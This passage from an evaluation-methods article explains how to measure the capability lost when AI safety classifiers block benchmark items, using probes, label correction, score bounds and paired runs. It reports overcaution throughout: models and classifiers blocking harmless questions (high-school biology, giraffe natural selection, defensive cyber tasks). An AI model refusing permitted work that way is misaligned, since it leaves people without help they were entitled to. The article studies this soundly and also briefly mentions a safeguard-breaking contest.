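| Adjacent | High-school biology 15, college chemistry 9, college medicine 8 | 32 of 45 |
| Targeted | Virology 11, computer security 0 | 11 of 30 |
| All | | 43 of 120 |

Each question ran in its own Claude Code session, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. A script counted a block whenever Claude Code returned its usage-policy error, so the count involved no judgment. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same set-up, so a fault in the harness is unlikely to have caused the blocks. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how many phases can coexist in a three-component mixture, neither of which seems harmful by any plausible standard.

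The probe's headline figure is a false-positive rate of 36%. This is an average of the three group rates, weighted by the number of questions in each group:

$$\frac{45}{120}\times 0\%+\frac{45}{120}\times 71.1\%+\frac{30}{120}\times 36.7\%=35.8\%$$

The weights reflect only how many subjects the probe put in each group. At the same rates, a benchmark with 10% adjacent questions and 90% unrelated ones would have about 7% of its items blocked, and one made up entirely of adjacent questions would have 71% blocked. To predict the effect on another benchmark, an evaluator should use the group rates rather than the headline figure.

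The 36% also counts the 11 virology blocks as false positives. That is reasonable under the harm standard, since these are textbook questions. The policy standard is unclear here because Anthropic's August update was meant to let educational biology through but kept virology on the list of dual-use subjects. If the virology blocks are correct, 32 false positives remain. They make up 36% of the 90 questions outside the targeted subjects, 27% of all 120 questions and 74% of all blocks. Any of these could be called the "false-positive rate", but the capability-loss formula uses the share of all questions, which is 27% here.

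With 15 questions per subject, the block rates are imprecise. All 15 high-school biology questions were blocked, which has probability $p^{15}$ if the true block rate is $p$. The usual exact 95% interval includes every value of $p$ for which this probability is at least 2.5%, so it runs from 78% to 100%. None of the 45 questions in the unrelated subjects were blocked, which has probability $(1-p)^{45}$ and gives an interval from 0% to 7.9%. For computer security, where none of the 15 questions were blocked, the interval runs from 0% to 22%.

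The probe's most striking finding is that Fable 5 blocked high-school biology more than virology (15 against 11), but the difference may be due to chance. If both subjects had the same block rate, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten.

These calculations treat the questions as random draws, but the probe used the first 15 in each subject's file, although drawing 15 at random would have taken no extra effort. If neighboring questions come from the same exam or cover the same topic, the first 15 provide less information than 15 random ones, and the intervals should be wider than calculated.

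### Labeling by provenance

An evaluator can also label requests by their source. If everyone who wrote them was doing legitimate work, the evaluator can count every refusal as a false positive without judging each request. Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) did this in *Defensive Refusal Bias* with 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers.

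The models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (securing a computer's configuration), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis. The study covered refusals in general, used three older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B), and detected refusals from the wording of the responses, so its rates are weak evidence of how often a safety classifier would block the same requests. It is also somewhat unclear whether the 12.2% includes deflections and vague answers. Campbell and colleagues count these together with outright refusals, but *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) gives the same figure for outright refusals alone.

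Provenance is good evidence of what the requester wanted but weaker evidence of what the answer could do. One student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, as training for a competition team. The purpose was legitimate, but Anthropic's policy puts this technique, password spraying, in the high-risk tier, so a block would be correct under the policy but a false positive by provenance. Labeling by provenance overcounts false positives in cases like this. The two labels would agree on many of the competition's requests, because malware analysis and incident response are in the benign tier.

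Many benchmark items also come from a known source, such as a medical exam or an open-source project, and evaluators often inherit their labels from earlier collections. Those labels can be wrong. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) studied a detector of malicious instructions to AI agents and looked at 143 of its apparent false positives. Eight were chosen at random and read. One was a request for software to hijack a vehicle's control system, which had been labelled benign, so the detector was right. Another asked for sexually explicit fiction, which the labels did not cover. Two problem cases in eight are compatible with a true share anywhere from 3% to 65%, but they are reason enough to read a sample before trusting inherited labels.

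### Expert review

Expert reviewers can separate items that labels based on subject and provenance would group together. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), experts wrote 107 biology tasks, some of them routine research and the rest red-team tasks, which stand in for misuse. A label based on subject alone would have put both kinds in the same group. In one pair, for example, both tasks ask for help with cloning a gene and producing its protein, a common laboratory procedure. The models and harnesses that refused more red-team tasks also refused more routine ones, and in most cases the provider's filter caused more of the refusals than the model did.

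Reviewers need written criteria. Weidener and colleagues set five conditions for the 15 prompts in *RefusalBench* that a model should refuse. Each prompt had to involve a high-risk biological agent, state a harmful goal, ask for practical steps, lack any defensive or medical purpose, and be specific enough for independent reviewers to agree that a refusal was right. The last condition suits a set of clear-cut examples, but it removes borderline cases, so reviewers will agree more often on such a set than on real blocks.

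The standard measure of agreement between two reviewers is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two people labeled 200 model responses as refusal or compliance. They agreed on 90.5% of them, for a kappa of 0.81.

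That number is reassuring, but the question was fairly easy. A refusal is usually plain from the text, and the stop reason identifies a classifier block. It is harder to decide whether the request deserved a refusal. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports kappas of 0.74 to 0.82 for spotting refusals but only 0.08 to 0.25 for a structured scoring of intent. Its reviewers agreed perfectly on false refusals, but the study had already designated those prompts as benign, so the reviewers did not have to judge whether the requests deserved refusal. Biology may be especially hard, because the boundary between dangerous and beneficial knowledge is "exceptionally narrow", according to *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of biology refusals.

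At least two people who know the field should review each block independently, with a third to settle disagreements. They should apply the policy standard and the harm standard as separate questions, because reviewers asked only whether a block was "reasonable" may each choose a different standard. It also helps to mix in some items that the classifier let through and hide which ones were blocked, since reviewers may otherwise take a block as a sign of danger.

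Few evaluators can afford to do this for thousands of blocks, so a cheaper labeler often labels most of them. To measure how often Fable 5.1 blocks defensive coding, Anthropic had a language model apply the company's policy to samples of real traffic and pick out the purely defensive sessions. An automated labeler makes mistakes, but an evaluator who knows its error rate can correct for them.

### Correcting for labeling errors

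The usual correction is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978, which epidemiologists widely use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here, the test is the cheap labeler, and the condition it tests for is a block being a false positive. The labeler's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of false positives that it labels as false positives. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of correct blocks that it labels as correct.

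Let $\pi$ be the true share of blocks that are false positives and $p$ the share that the labeler reports. The reported share has two parts, the false positives it caught and the correct blocks it mislabeled:

$$p=Se\,\pi+(1-Sp)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does for language-model graders, gives

$$\pi=\frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

Take an invented example in which experts reviewed 100 blocks from an earlier run and judged 50 to be false positives and 50 correct. The cheap labeler had caught 45 of the 50 false positives ($Se=0.90$) and recognized 35 of the 50 correct blocks ($Sp=0.70$). In a new run of 1,000 items with 200 blocks, it labels 120 blocks, or 60%, as false positives. The corrected share is

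$$\pi=\frac{0.60+0.70-1}{0.90+0.70-1}=\frac{0.30}{0.60}=0.50$$

So about 100 of the 200 blocks are false positives. The uncertainty is large because the error rates come from only 50 blocks each. The delta method gives an approximate 95% interval of 37% to 63%, or 75 to 125 blocks. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) uses this method for the same formula. If an item has several trials, its blocks are not independent and the interval should be wider. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole groups of related cases, along with the labeler's error rates, and recalculating the estimate.

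If experts can review a random sample of 100 blocks from the new run, counting their verdicts is better than using the formula. The margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points, and the evaluator doesn't have to assume that the labeler's error rates have stayed the same. The formula is more useful for applying one expert review to many runs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this is possible in principle across different models, provided that the labeler behaves the same way on each.

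Campbell and colleagues' data show that the formula can give an impossible answer when that kind of assumption fails. To check their refusal detector, which looked for typical phrases, three of them labeled 200 responses by hand. The detector flagged 50% as refusals, the majority of the human labelers marked 35%, and the two methods agreed on 80% of responses. These figures imply that the detector caught 65 of 70 real refusals and wrongly flagged 35 of the other 130 responses, for a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.73. With these values and the overall refusal rate of 12.2%, the formula gives a corrected rate of minus 22%.

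The trouble is probably the sample. Campbell and colleagues describe it as random, but a random 200 should have contained about 24 flagged responses, not 100. An even split would make sense if they had deliberately picked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses. In that case the right calculation uses the share of real refusals in each group, 65% of the flagged and 5% of the unflagged:

$$0.122\times 0.65+0.878\times 0.05=0.123$$

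The overall rate barely changes, although about a third of the individual labels would be wrong. Campbell and colleagues conclude from the check that their rates are upper bounds, but that would not follow if the sample was balanced in this way.

The formula gives a negative estimate whenever the labeler reports fewer positives than its false alarms alone should produce. Replacing negative estimates with zero, as some evaluators do, biases the average upward when true positives are rare. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found this bias in simulations of antibody surveys where at most 5% of people had been infected and the test's specificity was 95% or lower. The formula also becomes unstable when $Se+Sp-1$ is small. A 5-point error in specificity moves the estimate by about 4 points in the invented example, where $Se+Sp-1$ is 0.6, but would move it by about 25 points if $Se+Sp-1$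 were 0.1.

Labeling purely by provenance is the extreme case. It marks every block as a false positive, so its sensitivity is 1, its specificity is 0, and the formula divides by zero. The count can then serve only as an upper bound. Counts from a labeler that never reports a false positive can't be corrected either, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) shows for an automated monitor that flagged nothing. According to the same paper, error rates measured per task cannot correct labels assigned per step.

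### Effect on the estimated loss

Labeling errors affect only $L_F$, the capability loss due to false positives. They don't change the total loss, $L$, because it includes every block. When blocks count as wrong answers, labeling a correct block as a false positive can only raise $L_F$, and missing a false positive can only lower it. Labeling blocks by subject can cause either error. Treating all virology blocks as correct misses the harmless questions among them, while treating all biology blocks as false positives may include a few that the developer meant to stop.

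The size of the bias depends on how well the model would have done on the mislabeled items. Suppose that in the invented run it would have got 80% of the 100 false positives and 40% of the 100 correct blocks right. With blocks counted as wrong, the true $L_F$ is 8.0 points and the total loss is 12 points. The cheap labeler's group of 120 contains 90 real false positives and 30 correct blocks. At those rates, the model would have got 72 of the false positives and 12 of the correct blocks right, so the estimated $L_F$ is 8.4 points, which is 0.4 points too high.

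Correcting only the number of blocks makes this worse. The corrected share is 10% of all items, but the model's accuracy on the labeler's mixed group is 70%, and multiplying the two gives 7.0 points. It is better to apply the correction to the points themselves. If $L_{lab}$ is the loss on the blocks labeled as false positives,

$$L_F=\frac{L_{lab}-(1-Sp)\,L}{Se+Sp-1}=\frac{8.4-0.30\times 12}{0.60}=8.0$$

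The correction works if the labeler's mistakes are unrelated to whether the model would have answered correctly, both among the false positives and among the correct blocks. That may not hold, because difficult technical questions tend to look more dangerous. A labeler may therefore label harmless but hard items as correct blocks, and risky but easy ones as false positives. Both mistakes would make the corrected $L_F$ too high.

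With fallback, the effect of a mislabeled item also depends on the second model. If that model correctly answered an item that the tested model would have missed, the item's loss is negative, and wrongly including it lowers $L_F$.

Labeling a block as a false positive does not show how accurately the model would have answered the blocked item. This problem is worst in subjects such as high-school biology in the MMLU probe, where the classifier left no answers from which to estimate accuracy.

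## Scoring blocked items as wrong, leaving them out, or using another model's answer

When a safety classifier blocks an item, evaluators usually count it as wrong, leave it out of the test, or use a fallback model's answer. Each of the resulting scores can be useful, but none reliably matches the score the model would get without the classifier, and on some benchmarks they differ by more than 30 points.

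### What each rule measures

Scoring blocked items as wrong gives the success rate for a customer who sends the same tasks through the API with fallback turned off. The blended score, which uses another model's answers for the blocked items, gives the success rate for a customer who has fallback on and doesn't care which model answers. Leaving the blocked items out measures the tested model only on tasks the classifiers let through, which matters most to someone whose work rarely triggers them.

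To see how far each score is from the unfiltered one, split the items into those the classifiers allowed and those they blocked. Let $b$ be the block rate, $\bar u_A$ the model's accuracy on the allowed items, $\bar u_B$ the accuracy it would have had on the blocked items, and $\bar c_B$ the fallback model's accuracy on those same blocked items. The unfiltered score is

$$U=(1-b)\,\bar u_A+b\,\bar u_B$$

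Subtracting $U$ from each score gives its bias. The last column of the table shows what the formulas give for the invented 100-item benchmark used earlier, where the classifier blocked 20 items, the model would have got 12 of them right, and the unfiltered score was 80%.

| Rule | Score | Bias | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks count as wrong | $(1-b)\,\bar u_A$ | $-b\,\bar u_B$ | 68%, 12 points too low |
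| Blocked items left out | $\bar u_A$ | $b\,(\bar u_A-\bar u_B)$ | 85%, 5 points too high |
| Fallback answers count | $(1-b)\,\bar u_A+b\,\bar c_B$ | $b\,(\bar c_B-\bar u_B)$ | 77%, 3 points too low |

Counting blocked items as wrong never overstates the score on average. Leaving them out overstates it when the blocked items are harder than the rest, which is probably the usual case because classifiers cover subjects where questions tend to be hard. But a classifier that blocks high-school biology removes some of the easiest items in a science test, so the score on the remaining items is too low.

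The blended score is usually too low because the fallback model is usually weaker. The bias is small if both models would get nearly all the blocked items right, or nearly all of them wrong. The score can also change when the tested model doesn't, because the developer can switch to a better fallback model while keeping the same classifiers.

Leaving items out can also change which of two models scores higher. Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on everyday agent tasks. Fable refused 26 tasks that Opus finished. Tessl excluded those tasks, and Fable averaged 92.9 points on the remaining 917, while Opus averaged 92.0. If the refusals had counted as zero, Fable's average over all 943 tasks would have been 90.3. Opus would then have led if it averaged more than about 32 points on the 26 excluded tasks, which seems very likely given its average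 of 92.0 on the others. Tessl warns that the near-tie covers only the tasks Fable did not refuse.

### Bounds that need no assumption about the blocked items

An evaluator who doesn't want to guess at $\bar u_B$ can still work out the lowest and highest values the unfiltered score could take. Suppose a benchmark has $n$ items, the classifiers blocked $k$ of them, and the model got $c$ of the others right. At worst, the model would have failed every blocked item, and at best it would have got them all right:

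$$\frac{c}{n}\;\le\;U\;\le\;\frac{c+k}{n}$$

In the invented example, the bounds are 68% and 88%. Economists call these Manski bounds, after Charles Manski. The distance between them is $k/n$, the block rate, so the range goes from tight to nearly useless as more items are blocked. All three scoring rules give results inside the bounds, so the bounds alone can't show that any of them is wrong.

Many evaluators publish only a blended score, $y$, and a block rate, $b$. The range of possible unfiltered scores is then wider, because readers can't tell how many of the fallback answers were right. The unfiltered score could be as low as $y-b$, if the fallback model got every blocked item right and the tested model would have got them all wrong, or as high as $y+b$ in the opposite case.

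The bounds make no assumption about the blocked items, but they require an accurate count of them. PeerRank's software logged all of Fable's refusals as successful calls, so $k$ would have been zero and both bounds would have equalled the same wrong number. The bounds also assume that the classifiers have no effect on the items they let through and that marks run from 0 to 1. If a benchmark deducts a mark for a wrong answer, each blocked item could score anywhere from −1 to 1, which doubles the width of the range. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, since another run of the same model would give a somewhat different $c$.

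### Gemini Pro in 2023

In December 2023, Google's Gemini Pro sometimes returned an error instead of answering a sensitive question. In *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested it with the default filter settings and counted blocked questions as wrong. Gemini Pro scored 64.12% on MMLU, compared with 67.75% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The API returned an answer to more than 95% of questions in most of the 57 subjects, but to only 85% in moral scenarios and 28% in human sexuality. Those two subjects contain 895 and 131 of the test's 14,042 questions, so the filters blocked about 230 questions in them, or 1.6% of the test. Even if Gemini Pro had got all of those right, it would still have finished behind GPT-3.5 Turbo.

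If the filters blocked close to 5% of questions in every remaining subject, the upper bound on Gemini Pro's score would rise to about 70%, and it would have needed only about 58% accuracy on the blocked questions to match GPT-3.5 Turbo. Block rates that high in every subject are unlikely, so Gemini Pro was probably behind, but the published response rates are too coarse to prove it.

Akter and colleagues also ran MMLU with a prompt that told the models to reason before answering. In that version, the marking script entered "C" whenever it could not find an answer. If blocked responses went through the same script, roughly a quarter of them would have been marked correct by chance, whereas missing answers are usually scored as wrong or left out.

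The choice of rule mattered much more in translation. Akter and colleagues had the models translate sentences from English into 20 languages and scored each translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. Gemini Pro blocked more than half the sentences in 12 of the languages, and most of its scores in those languages were at or near zero. The table shows the average score across languages, with each language weighted equally.

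| Languages | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 21.7 | 40.0 |
| The 8 with fewer blocks | 53.3 | 52.4 |
| The 12 with more than half blocked | 0.6 | 31.7 |

Gemini Pro is slightly ahead if the 12 heavily blocked languages are dropped and far behind if they are kept. Neither average is a good estimate of how well it could have done on all 20 languages without the filters. The average without the 12 languages, 53.3, is almost certainly too high, because most of them had little text to train on and GPT-3.5 Turbo also did much worse on them.

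About two months later, *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs LLaMA on Multilingual Sentiment Analysis* (2024) instead left blocked responses out of its performance figures and analyzed them separately as a safety matter. Google let users turn the filters down or off, but the study kept the defaults to assess the models as supplied. The evaluators of 2023 and 2024 could therefore have come close to an unfiltered score by changing a setting. Fable's public users have no such setting, so the scoring rule matters more now.

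### SRE Bench

The bounds can be far apart, as they are on Vals AI's SRE Bench. (SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.) Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model often refused tasks related to biology and cybersecurity, so the firm ran it with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. The firm then recalculated some scores, counting every fallback-assisted task as a failure. On SRE Bench, the fallback models assisted with 195 of the 262 tasks, and counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 22.90% to 10.69%.

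Since 22.90% of 262 tasks is 60 and 10.69% is 28, Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, and the other 32 passes came from the 195 tasks on which it had help. These counts are enough to calculate the scores that Vals AI did not report.

| Treatment of the 195 fallback-assisted tasks | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All count as wrong (lower bound) | 28/262 | 10.7% |
| Fallback models' work counts | 60/262 | 22.9% |
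| Left out | 28/67 | 41.8% |
| All count as right (upper bound) | 223/262 | 85.1% |

The unfiltered score could be anywhere from 10.7% to 85.1%. If blocked items count as wrong, the capability loss is therefore between zero and 74 points. If another model's answers are used for them, the result could be anything from a loss of 62 points to a gain of 12. Allowing for sampling error widens the range for the unfiltered score to about 7% to 89%.

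The 41.8% comes entirely from Fable 5.1's own work, but it is based on only 67 tasks, so its standard error is about 6 points, compared with 2.6 for the blended score. It is also an accurate estimate only if the other 195 tasks were about equally hard for the model. The pass rate of 16.4% on those tasks gives some reason to doubt that, although the fallback models may have been weaker, or the handover in the middle of a task may have disrupted the work. Running Opus 5 alone on all 262 tasks would help to separate these explanations. If it also did much better on the 67 than on the 195, the blocked tasks are probably harder.

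The range narrows a little under the fairly mild assumption that Fable 5.1 alone would have done at least as well on the 195 tasks as it did with weaker models taking over. The unfiltered score is then at least 22.9%, but the upper bound stays at 85.1%, so we can learn very little from the run about Fable 5.1's underlying ability on this kind of work. The run does show that a customer with similar tasks will mostly get another model.

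The same method works well when fewer tasks are blocked. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 23 of 267 tasks used a fallback model, so the bounds are less than 9 points apart. Even some legal tasks needed a fallback model. Counting those tasks as failures lowered Fable 5.1's score from 55.29% to 54.33% on Legal Research Bench and from 6.67% to 5.83% on a legal benchmark made by the company Harvey.

Vals AI's overall index fell by only about one point, from 67.87% to 66.85%, so a reader who saw only the index would conclude that the choice of rule hardly matters. The firm's list of results for the model seems to mix the rules. It includes the blended 22.90% for SRE Bench but 5.83%, apparently the stricter score, for Harvey's benchmark.

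### GPQA Diamond

The estimated capability loss on GPQA Diamond depends heavily on the scoring rule. Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 55.56% when refused questions counted as wrong and at 93.18% when Opus 4.8's answers to them counted instead. Anthropic reported 94.1% for Mythos 5, so the implied loss is 38.5 points under the first rule and 0.9 points under the second.

The larger figure is a real loss for a customer who has fallback turned off, but the smaller one is too uncertain to count as a loss. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports an error of 1.94 points on the blended score, and the firm's methodology describes its error bars as standard errors. Counting only that error, the 95% range runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 3. Anthropic's score has its own error, and the two organizations ran the benchmark separately with their own set-ups. A difference in prompts or settings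 could easily shift a score by a point.

Vals AI's page gives no count of the refused questions, but the two scores imply that Fable refused between about 75 and 88 of the 198. The fallback answers added 37.6 points, so Fable must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It got 55.6% of all the questions right by itself, so it can't have refused more than the other 44.4%.

Leaving the refused questions out would therefore give a score of at least 89.1% (55.56/62.38). If Opus 4.8 got 93% of the refused questions right, Fable refused about 40% of the test and scored 93.3% on the rest. Leaving the questions out and using the fallback answers would then both give scores within a percentage point of Anthropic's 94.1%.

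On SRE Bench, those two rules gave results 19 points apart. They agree on GPQA Diamond because strong models now answer nearly every question on it correctly, so it matters little which questions remain or which model answers them. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. A small loss on such a test is weak evidence that the loss would be small on a harder one.

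Averages also obscure this effect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting Fable 5's refusals as failures lowered its overall Vals Index score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its GPQA Diamond score by more than 37 points.

### Artificial Analysis and Humanity's Last Exam

Artificial Analysis (2026) says it evaluated Fable 5 before release in support of Anthropic, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. It published the blended scores in a launch-day article. Fallbacks occurred on roughly 8% of its index tasks, mostly on science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-written questions, the fallback rate was 9% and the blended score was 53%.

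With a blended score of 53% and a block rate of 9%, the unfiltered score must be between 44% and 62%. Anthropic's own result for Mythos 5 is inside that range, at 59.0% without tools, according to a table of Anthropic's figures in R&D World (2026). The difference between 59% and 53% suggests a loss of 6 points.

Most of those 6 points probably come from differences between the two test set-ups. The same table gives Opus 4.8 49.8%, but in Artificial Analysis's tests it was more than 7 points behind Fable, which puts it below 46%. So Opus 4.8, the fallback model, also scored about 4 points lower with Artificial Analysis than with Anthropic when tested by itself.

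Comparing each score with Opus 4.8's in the same tests removes the part of the difference that also appears in Opus 4.8's scores. Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by 9.2 points in Anthropic's tests, and Fable 5 led it by a little over 7 in Artificial Analysis's, which leaves a loss of about 2 points at most. This estimate assumes that Artificial Analysis also tested without tools and that the change of set-up affected both models equally. Neither assumption is certain, but a loss of 2 points is more believable than one of 6.

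Blending also makes the tested model look more like its fallback. The two models can't really differ on the 9% of questions Opus 4.8 answered for Fable, so Fable's whole lead must come from the other 91%. An overall lead of 7 points therefore means a lead of about 7.7 points on the questions Fable answered itself.

Artificial Analysis still labels Fable 5's score "with fallback". When Anthropic released Opus 5, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported 61 points for Opus 5 on the firm's index and 60 for Fable 5 with fallback. If Fable's fallback rate was still near 8%, the blocks could easily account for the one-point difference. The ranking is useful to someone choosing a product, but it doesn't show that Opus 5 is the more capable model.

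### Agents' Last Exam

On some benchmarks, the published numbers are inconsistent. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,490 tasks based on projects that professionals had completed, and made 150 of them public. An agent does each task on a virtual computer, and a program checks the result against a reference or a set of marking criteria.

For Fable 5, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks it did alone and 17.6% on the tasks where Opus 4.8 took over for some or all of the work. The composite rate was 22.0%. The composite should be an average of the other two, weighted by the share of tasks in each group. If $w$ is the share on which Opus 4.8 took over,

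$$22.8\,(1-w)+17.6\,w=22.0\quad\Rightarrow\quad w=\frac{22.8-22.0}{22.8-17.6}=0.154$$

So about 15% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8. But the same article reports that Fable refused about 35% of tasks, which would have made the composite 21.0%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because it could only put $w$ between about 13% and 17%.

The 35% might count every task in which a classifier fired at least once, including some that Fable then finished alone. The percentages might also come from different sets of tasks. The current leaderboard doesn't resolve the discrepancy, since Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers a newer set of 122 tasks and no longer lists Fable 5.

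The bounds depend heavily on the share of tasks the classifiers diverted. The unfiltered pass rate is between about 19% and 35% if they diverted 15% of tasks, and between about 15% and 50% if they diverted 35%.

The gap between 22.8% and 17.6% also doesn't measure the harm done by switching models, because the two rates come from different tasks. The lower rate may be based on very few tasks. If the evaluators used the 150 public tasks and 15% of them went to Opus 4.8, it comes from about 23 tasks with four passes, and one more pass would have raised it by about 4 percentage points.

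Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 suggest that leaving out the diverted tasks introduced little bias here. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of all tasks and 23.8% of what appears to be the set Fable did alone, so the remaining tasks were about as hard for GPT-5.5 as the full set. If the same was true for Fable, 22.8% is a reasonable estimate of its unfiltered pass rate in that harness.

### Retrying and rewording

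Retrying a blocked item seldom gets it past the classifiers, according to Anthropic's documentation, so evaluators can rarely avoid choosing among these methods by resending items until the tested model answers. The attempts that do get through may not be typical.

In LatchBio's tests of Fable 5.1, for example, many refusals came after the model had opened a data file. If opening the file triggers the classifier, attempts in which the model never opens it are less likely to be blocked, but also more likely to give a poor answer. Scoring only the unblocked attempts would then make the model look worse than it is.

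Retries can also raise the score. If a model has a 50% chance of passing a task and the evaluator keeps the better of two completed attempts, the pass rate becomes 75%. To avoid this, the evaluator has to keep the first completed attempt, whatever its result. If the evaluator moves only the blocked items to a harness that triggers fewer blocks, as Claude Code did compared with Pi in LatchBio's tests, the final score combines two set-ups that may differ in how much they help the model.

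Rewording a blocked item changes what the test measures. Taking out the name of a virus may make the item harder by removing a fact the model needs, while replacing a technical term with a description may make it easier by giving away part of the answer. The evaluator can't measure this bias on the tested model, because there is no answer to the original wording to compare with. Giving both wordings to a model without classifiers shows whether the change made the item easier or harder for that model, though the effect on the tested model could differ. A score on reworded items is best reported separately, with the original items still counted as blocked in the main result.

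## Running the same model with and without its classifiers

The direct way to find out how a model would have done on blocked items is to run it on the same items twice, once with its classifiers on and once with them off. No rule for scoring blocked items can show this. The difference between the two scores is the capability loss, plus some chance variation and the effect of anything else that changed between the runs. Anthropic has published six such pairs. Three have gaps under one point, and the other three have gaps of about 3 to 5 points, which is close to what chance could produce.

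### Setting up the two runs

The evaluator runs each item with the classifiers on and with them off, keeping the weights, harness, standing instructions, tools, time and memory limits, and effort setting (how much the model reasons before answering) the same. Each item gets the same number of trials in both conditions. Running the two conditions side by side, with the items in random order, keeps a slow server or a software update from affecting only one of them. The evaluator chooses the scoring rule for blocked items in advance, uses the same grader for both conditions, and subtracts the scores item by item.

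Time limits can affect results a lot. Anthropic changed its Terminal-Bench harness because, at one high effort setting, the old one produced 2.7 times as many timeouts as the new one. A fallback model that takes over partway through a task may have less time left than it needs, so a tight limit can make the capability lost to false positives look larger.

Unequal numbers of trials do not bias the comparison if the score is an average and every item has the same weight. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the test, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 ten times per task and Fable 5.1 fifteen times. If the score were the best of several attempts, the arm with more trials would have an unfair advantage.

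The comparison also has to use the tested model's own classifiers. For a public contest to break Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 a system that it describes as similar but not identical to Fable 5's. It used the same second-stage classifier but had to retrain the probe, because the probe reads a particular model's internal activity. Block rates from one system may therefore not hold for the other.

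### The estimate and its margin of error

Let $\bar u_i$ be the average score on item $i$ over its trials with the classifiers off, $\bar f_i$ the average with them on, and $D_i=\bar u_i-\bar f_i$ the difference. With $n$ items, the estimated loss is the average difference:

$$\hat L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i$$

Its standard error comes from how much the differences vary between items:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (D_i-\hat L)^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

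The 95% margin is about 1.96 times this standard error. Statisticians call this method clustering by item, because the formula treats all the trials of an item (here, a task) as one observation. Five trials of one task give less information than single trials of five tasks, because a classifier that blocks a task once will probably block it again.

This standard error applies when the evaluator wants to know the loss on tasks of this kind in general. For the loss on these particular items, only luck between runs matters. If each item has $m$ trials per arm, and $s_{u,i}^2$ and $s_{f,i}^2$ are the variances of the trial scores on item $i$, the standard error is

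$$SE_{\text{fixed}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{s_{u,i}^2+s_{f,i}^2}{m}}$$

It is usually smaller, and it needs at least two trials per item in each arm.

With one trial per item and pass-or-fail marking, the usual test is McNemar's, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar. It ignores items that came out the same in both arms. Let $r$ be the number of items the model got right only with the classifiers off, and $s$ the number it got right only with them on. The estimated loss is $(r-s)/n$. If the classifiers made no difference, each of these items would be equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

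$$\chi^2=\frac{(r-s)^2}{r+s}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When $r+s$ is below about 25, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

In the invented 100-item benchmark, the model got 80 items right with the classifiers off and 68 with them on, counting blocks as wrong. If luck played no part, $r$ is 12 and $s$ is 0. Twelve coin tosses all land the same way about once in 2,000 tries, so the loss is clearly real. If the evaluator had used a different set of 100 items for each run, the same two scores would have given a borderline p-value of about 0.05.

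Pairing, or running the same items with and without the classifiers, cancels out differences in item difficulty. If the two arms used separate sets, one set might be easier, and an evaluator couldn't tell that apart from the effect of the classifiers. In the example, the standard error is 3.3 points with pairing and 6.1 without. Reaching 3.3 points with separate sets would take about 350 items per arm instead of 100.

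Random variation between runs reduces the advantage of pairing. Suppose the model also loses five unblocked items and gains five others by chance. Then $r$ is 17, $s$ is 5 and the exact p-value is 0.017. The standard error rises to 4.6 points, and separate sets would need only about 180 items per arm to match it. Running more trials per item reduces this variation, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of items, since a different set might contain more or fewer of the kind that get blocked.

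### Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the most informative of the June pairs because it is the only one for which Anthropic gives a fallback rate. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of its trials falling back to Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% by itself. All three ran in the same harness at the same effort setting. Anthropic gives no trial count for Fable 5, but it probably had 445 trials like the other two, since 93 out of 445 is 20.9%.

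If the classifiers had no effect on the other trials, the gap of 3.7 points means an average loss of about 18 points on each diverted trial, as calculated earlier. Treating all the trials as independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.880\times 0.120}{445}+\frac{0.843\times 0.157}{445}}=0.023$$

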